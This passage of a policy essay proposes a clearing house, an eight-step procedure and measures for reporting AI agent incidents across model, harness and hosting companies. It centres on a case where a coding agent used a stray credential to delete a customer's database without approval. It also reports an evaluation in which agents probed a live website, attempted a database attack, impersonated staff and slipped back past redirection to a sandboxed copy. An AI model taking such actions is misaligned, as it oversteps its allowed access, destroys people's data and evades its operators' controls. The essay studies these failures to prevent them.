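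Aircraft also have serial numbers and registered owners, so a regulator can contact everyone who flies an affected type. Many agents, by contrast, run on private computers, and their harnesses change so often that few customers may still be using a faulty version by the time an engineer diagnoses it. An inspector can find a crack in a blade, but a model that misuses a token in one run out of a hundred will pass most inspections.

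The last difference is that the FAA has power over airlines and can stop one from flying. PocketOS could ask Cursor or Anthropic for an explanation, but neither company had to give one.

Several features do carry over. Operators can report directly to the companies that make the parts, the first report can be short, near misses can be reported too, and whoever makes a correction can tell everyone exposed to the same fault. The remaining problem is how to connect several companies when none of them is responsible for the whole stack.

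### Contracts, a clearing house or an investigator

Companies could add reporting terms to their contracts. They could also send reports to a clearing house, a neutral body that forwards each report to every company that may control a cause of the failure. Or they could give an independent investigator access to the logs of every layer.

| | Contract terms | Clearing house | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
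| Who receives a report | The other party to the contract | Every member that may control a cause | The investigator, then the companies |
| Evidence available | Whatever the contract allows | A short report and any excerpts that members share | Full logs from every company that has agreed |
| Likely speed | Hours | Hours or days | Weeks or months |
| Main weakness | Companies with no contract between them | Members can withhold evidence | Cost, and dependence on consent or a law |

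Contract terms are the quickest to introduce, but they would have left a large gap in the PocketOS incident. Of the six possible pairs among the four companies involved, three were customer relationships: PocketOS with Cursor, PocketOS with Railway, and Cursor with Anthropic. Railway needed no contract with Cursor or Anthropic to receive the deletion request. Contracts would also be hard to scale. With 5 model providers, 20 harness makers and 50 hosting platforms, connecting every pair of companies in different layers would take 1,350 agreements, while a clearing house would need 75, one for each company.

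Since 1976, NASA has run a clearing house for confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. Its staff remove the names before sharing the lessons. NASA has no power to punish anyone, and the FAA, which does, generally doesn't penalise someone for an unintentional violation that they reported to NASA within ten days. AI has no close equivalent. The public AI incident databases draw largely on press reports, and by the time those appear, the most useful logs may be gone. The databases also don't pass cases on to companies such as Railway.

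An investigator could settle disputes that a clearing house can't. After an air accident in the United States, engineers from the airline and the manufacturer help the National Transportation Safety Board establish the facts, but the board itself decides the probable cause. The same method would suit a dispute over whether a model or a harness caused a deletion, because the engineers who built each one know things the others don't.

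When no investigator has access, even the basic facts can remain unknown. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes strange agent activity that the non-profit lab and its volunteers pieced together from public traces. In one case, agents used dozens of web addresses to carry pieces of code for answering a question about a jazz recording. The summary ends with "Model and operator unknown," so nobody knows which company to send a report to.

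Companies can also publish both sides of an incident without any of these arrangements. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes a test in which the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of the research group Epoch AI, attempted a database attack and impersonated Epoch's staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, they got back to the real site twice. Both organisations published accounts on the same day. Trajectory disclosed a lapse in oversight while a manager was on medical leave, and Epoch proposed standards for consent, monitoring and reporting.

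Neely argues that each organisation was open because it knew the other would publish. This is plausible, but he concedes that two reports are weak evidence. It was probably also easier to be open because nobody was harmed. A harness maker and a model provider arguing over a customer's lost database would have more reason to stay quiet.

The best choice is a clearing house, with contract terms that require its members to respond. An investigator would be worth the expense when the harm is severe, when two companies blame each other, or when the same failure returns after a supposed fix.

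### What today's embedded assessors can see and publish

Outside investigators have recently gained much better access to model providers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that the company has no veto over METR's findings.

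Redaction can still remove a great deal of evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A report on a deleted database would contain fewer secrets of that kind, but a harness maker trying to correct a fault needs the evidence more than the conclusion.

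OpenAI began a more limited programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's own alignment tests, with access to a few models and their raw reasoning. Transluce says this access isn't comparable to employee-level access, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who think the programme falls far short of the promise.

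The rules on publication have become less restrictive. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Under the new terms, Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's posted terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), say that OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both assessors may explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

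Two restrictions on publishing would matter a great deal after an accident. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and such a model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Those conversations are often the only way to learn who saw an alert and why nobody acted on it. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody above the company's management will at least see them.

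Little of this work extends to other layers. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers. None of the four has announced plans to examine a customer's failed run, another company's harness or a hosting platform's logs. A harness maker would learn of a relevant finding when the assessor published it, and a deployer might learn of it later.

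The assessors could still handle the model provider's part of a wider investigation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can report incidents, but that there are no standards yet for what they should be able to access or how they should report. Those standards should cover incident work from the start. An assessor inside Anthropic could search for the inputs and outputs of one failed run and confirm what they contained, without sending the raw text to Cursor.

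### A procedure in eight steps

The following procedure assumes a clearing house, here called the coordinator, with a small permanent staff. The deadlines are proposals. The early ones are shorter than aviation's because a company may delete an agent's logs within 30 days and a platform's recovery window may last only two days.

1. **Trigger.** Anyone can open a case when an agent has destroyed, altered or disclosed data without permission, spent money without permission, or used a credential outside its task. Reasonable suspicion is enough. The trigger should not require an attacker. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives security vulnerabilities the sort of advance warning that is usual in cybersecurity, and partly defines them by what malicious people could do with them. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour in another category, which is where PocketOS's would fall.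 Near misses go to the coordinator as monthly counts, unless the same one keeps happening.
2. **Hold on deletion.** The coordinator gives the case a number and immediately asks each company to preserve its records of the run. Companies have four hours to confirm, including at weekends. The hold covers the agent run and any affected resource, from a day before the damage to a day after, and expires after 90 days unless the coordinator extends it. The companies keep the records where they are.
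3. **Shared fields.** Every company involved gets the same short report, with the fields of the model report for PocketOS but no transcript. Excerpts go only to companies whose layer may contain a cause. Full logs stay with their owners, and an investigator reads them there if necessary.
4. **Redaction.** The deployer revokes any exposed token, then replaces each secret or name with a consistent label, such as CUSTOMER_1. An engineer can then tell that two steps involved the same customer without knowing who it was. The deployer keeps the original and lists what kinds of information it removed. The coordinator stores a digital fingerprint of the original, so that an investigator can later check that nobody has altered it.
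5. **Deadlines.** The coordinator circulates a timeline of the facts within 72 hours. The companies propose causes within ten days, and report their corrections or the reasons for delay within 30.
6. **A named owner for each cause.** The owner is a person who agrees to remove the cause or explain why the company won't. Accepting the work isn't an admission of fault. If nobody accepts a cause, the coordinator records it as unowned and the public summary says so.
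7. **Regression test.** The company that wants to close a cause supplies a test that fails on the old version and passes on the corrected one. The coordinator or another member repeats it. Tests of a model also need some variations that its provider hasn't seen.
8. **Public summary.** After 90 days, the coordinator publishes what happened, the likely causes, the corrections, the test results and anything still unresolved. Companies can ask for redactions but not for the removal of a finding, and the summary states where a redaction weakens the evidence. If publication would expose other users to an attack, the coordinator can delay those details until a fix is available. OpenAI already wants assessors to allow time for fixes before they publish, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports.

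Members would have to put the second and fifth steps in their contracts, because a company is unlikely to honor a voluntary hold when it expects the logs to embarrass it.

### A PocketOS-type case, hour by hour

The middle column below is invented, including the times. It assumes that PocketOS and its three suppliers had joined the arrangement before April 2026 and that Cursor's guardrails covered only git commands. The right column gives the known events.

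| Time after the deletion | Illustrative response | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | PocketOS opens a case and revokes the token | Crane tagged two Railway executives on X |
| 20 minutes | The coordinator sends a hold to Cursor, Anthropic and Railway; Railway's on-call engineer stops the removal of any surviving copy | No known hold |
| 2 hours | Railway finds a usable backup and begins restoring it | PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup of its own |
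| 4 hours | All three suppliers confirm what records they have | No known exchange of records |
| 24 hours | PocketOS supplies a redacted transcript | Rental companies were doing emergency paperwork |
| 30 hours | The coordinator matches the agent's command to Railway's log by time and token | Crane published his account at about this time |
| 48 hours | The four companies correct a draft timeline | Railway had restored the data by about this time |
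| 5 days | Cursor and Anthropic rerun the task with a fake token and an empty volume | Railway was making API deletions reversible |
| 7 days | Each cause has an owner | Railway's release note explained its change |
| 30 days | Railway and Cursor pass their tests; Anthropic reports a failure rate and a plan | No known correction from Cursor or Anthropic |
| 90 days | The coordinator publishes a summary with one cause still open | No joint account |

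Suppose the reruns on day five find that the model uses the fake token in 12 of 40 runs in Cursor and in 11 of 40 in a second harness. The difference between the harnesses is far too small to matter, so this result points to the model's tendency to use whatever credential it finds. But it doesn't excuse Cursor, because a check in the harness could have stopped all 12 deletions. The companies agree on four causes:

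| Cause | Owner | Correction | Test for closing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions through the API could not be undone | An engineer at Railway | Keep deleted volumes for 48 hours | Delete an empty volume through the API and restore it |
| The harness ran a cloud deletion without asking | An engineer at Cursor | Require the user's approval | Replay the recorded command; the harness must stop |
| The model used a credential outside its task | A researcher at Anthropic | Train a later model; warn customers meanwhile | 300 runs with varied files and tokens, without one use of the token |
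| A powerful token was in an unrelated file | Crane | Move tokens out of project files | Search for live tokens, and confirm that the old one no longer works |

Three of the causes could be closed within a month. Anthropic's cause would stay open until the company had a new model, which is reasonable as long as customers know it is still open.

The rental companies would benefit first. The restoration itself took only about 30 minutes, so a staffed channel on Friday afternoon might have spared them Saturday's disruption, provided somebody at Railway who knew about the backups was available.

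The arrangement might have helped more before the accident. If Railway had opened a case over antjanlaban's loss eleven days earlier and corrected the API within ten days, PocketOS could have restored its own volume. It isn't clear that an agent was involved in antjanlaban's loss, so hosting platforms should apply the first trigger to any unintended loss of live data through an API, whether or not an agent sent the request.

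### Privacy and trade secrets

Pausing deletion keeps data that a company may have promised to remove, so customers need to agree to it in advance, and the hold has to be narrow enough not to defeat that promise. A request for "all Cursor traffic on Friday" would preserve thousands of strangers' conversations to explain one deletion incident. A customer with zero data retention should keep its own encrypted copy of each run, because the model provider may have nothing to preserve. Without that copy, the customer should accept that some failures will never be fully explained.

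Redaction also removes useful information. If PocketOS removed every file name, nobody could tell that the token came from an unrelated file. Consistent labels solve part of this problem, and an investigator on the deployer's premises could check the rest.

Model providers and harness makers will worry that reports reveal how their products work. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that they'll redact quite freely if they're allowed to. They could reveal less by sharing tests instead of designs. Cursor could keep its system prompt private and give Anthropic a disposable environment in which Claude misuses a token, and Anthropic could report how often a new model fails without describing its training. This won't work when the prompt causes the failure. An investigator would then have to read the prompt under a confidentiality agreement and tell the model provider only which kind of instruction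 caused it.

Meetings between competitors also raise a risk under competition law, so the coordinator should keep prices, release dates and business plans out of case files and have a competition lawyer approve the forms.

### Legal exposure

An engineer may reasonably hesitate to write "our check failed" in a document that a claimant's lawyer could obtain. The law reduces this fear in existing safety systems. American courts can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, and a hospital's report about a medical device is generally inadmissible in a private lawsuit unless the person who made the report knew it was false. In both cases, claimants can still seek the underlying facts elsewhere.

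Members of a private arrangement can agree not to use one another's reports as admissions, but the agreement doesn't bind a car renter who never signed it. Until legislators provide some protection, reports should separate facts from opinions about fault. A factual statement such as "The harness ran the command without an approval event" is useful to an engineer, and the same information would appear in the logs anyway.

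Protection should cover the report, but never liability for the harm it describes. If reporting a deletion cancelled the victim's claim, companies would have less reason to prevent the next one. Protection should also depend on prompt reporting, as the FAA's leniency does.

### Too many reports

Agents run so often that even rare failures could overwhelm a small staff. Suppose the members' agents perform a million runs a day and one in 100,000 meets a trigger. That is 3,650 cases a year. At 20 hours each, they would take 73,000 hours, the work of about 43 full-time employees. But if nine in ten have a known cause and take 15 minutes to match to an existing case, the total falls to about 8,100 hours, which five people could manage.

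This saving depends on good matching. Two database deletions may look alike even if one resulted from a misused token and the other from a misread variable, and an automatic system that merged them would hide one of the causes. A person should check a random sample of the merged cases. The coordinator also shouldn't close reports for lack of a reply, as happens on some public issue trackers.

The members would have to pay for the staff. Fees based on the number of agent runs seem fairest, since heavy users create more of the work. But funding from the companies under investigation could weaken the coordinator's independence. Neely points out that insurers paid for early safety testing of ships and electrical equipment because they bore the losses. Insurers that cover damage caused by agents would have the same motive.

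### Measuring whether it works

The number of reports is a bad measure of success because it rises both when agents do more damage and when people start reporting damage they used to ignore. It is better to measure how often a failure recurs relative to how much the agents are used. If agents caused 20 unapproved deletions in 10 million runs one year and 30 in 30 million the next, the rate halved even though the count rose by half.

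The coordinator can estimate how many cases it never hears about by comparing two lists. Let $n_1$ be the number of failures that members reported, $n_2$ the number that an auditor found separately in support tickets and platform logs, and $m$ the number on both lists. If the lists are independent, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If members report 60 cases, the auditor finds 40, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 200 cases, so members report about 30% of them. The true share is probably lower, because a dramatic accident is more likely than a minor one to appear on both lists. This makes the number of cases on both lists, $m$, too large and the estimated total too small.

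Other measures should cover a case from start to finish: the median time until every company confirms the hold, the share of cases in which the coordinator can join all the layers' records, the share of causes with an owner after ten days, and the share of closed causes with a test that somebody else has repeated. The coordinator should publish these by company, because an average could hide a member that never answers.

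The last of these needs another check a year later, when the coordinator should rerun a random selection of old tests on current products to catch failures that have returned.

The members can also test the arrangement before anyone loses data. The coordinator could have a volunteer company delete a disposable database on a Friday evening and open a case without warning the others. By Monday, the coordinator would know who had answered, which logs were still available and whether anyone could match the agent's command to the platform's request.
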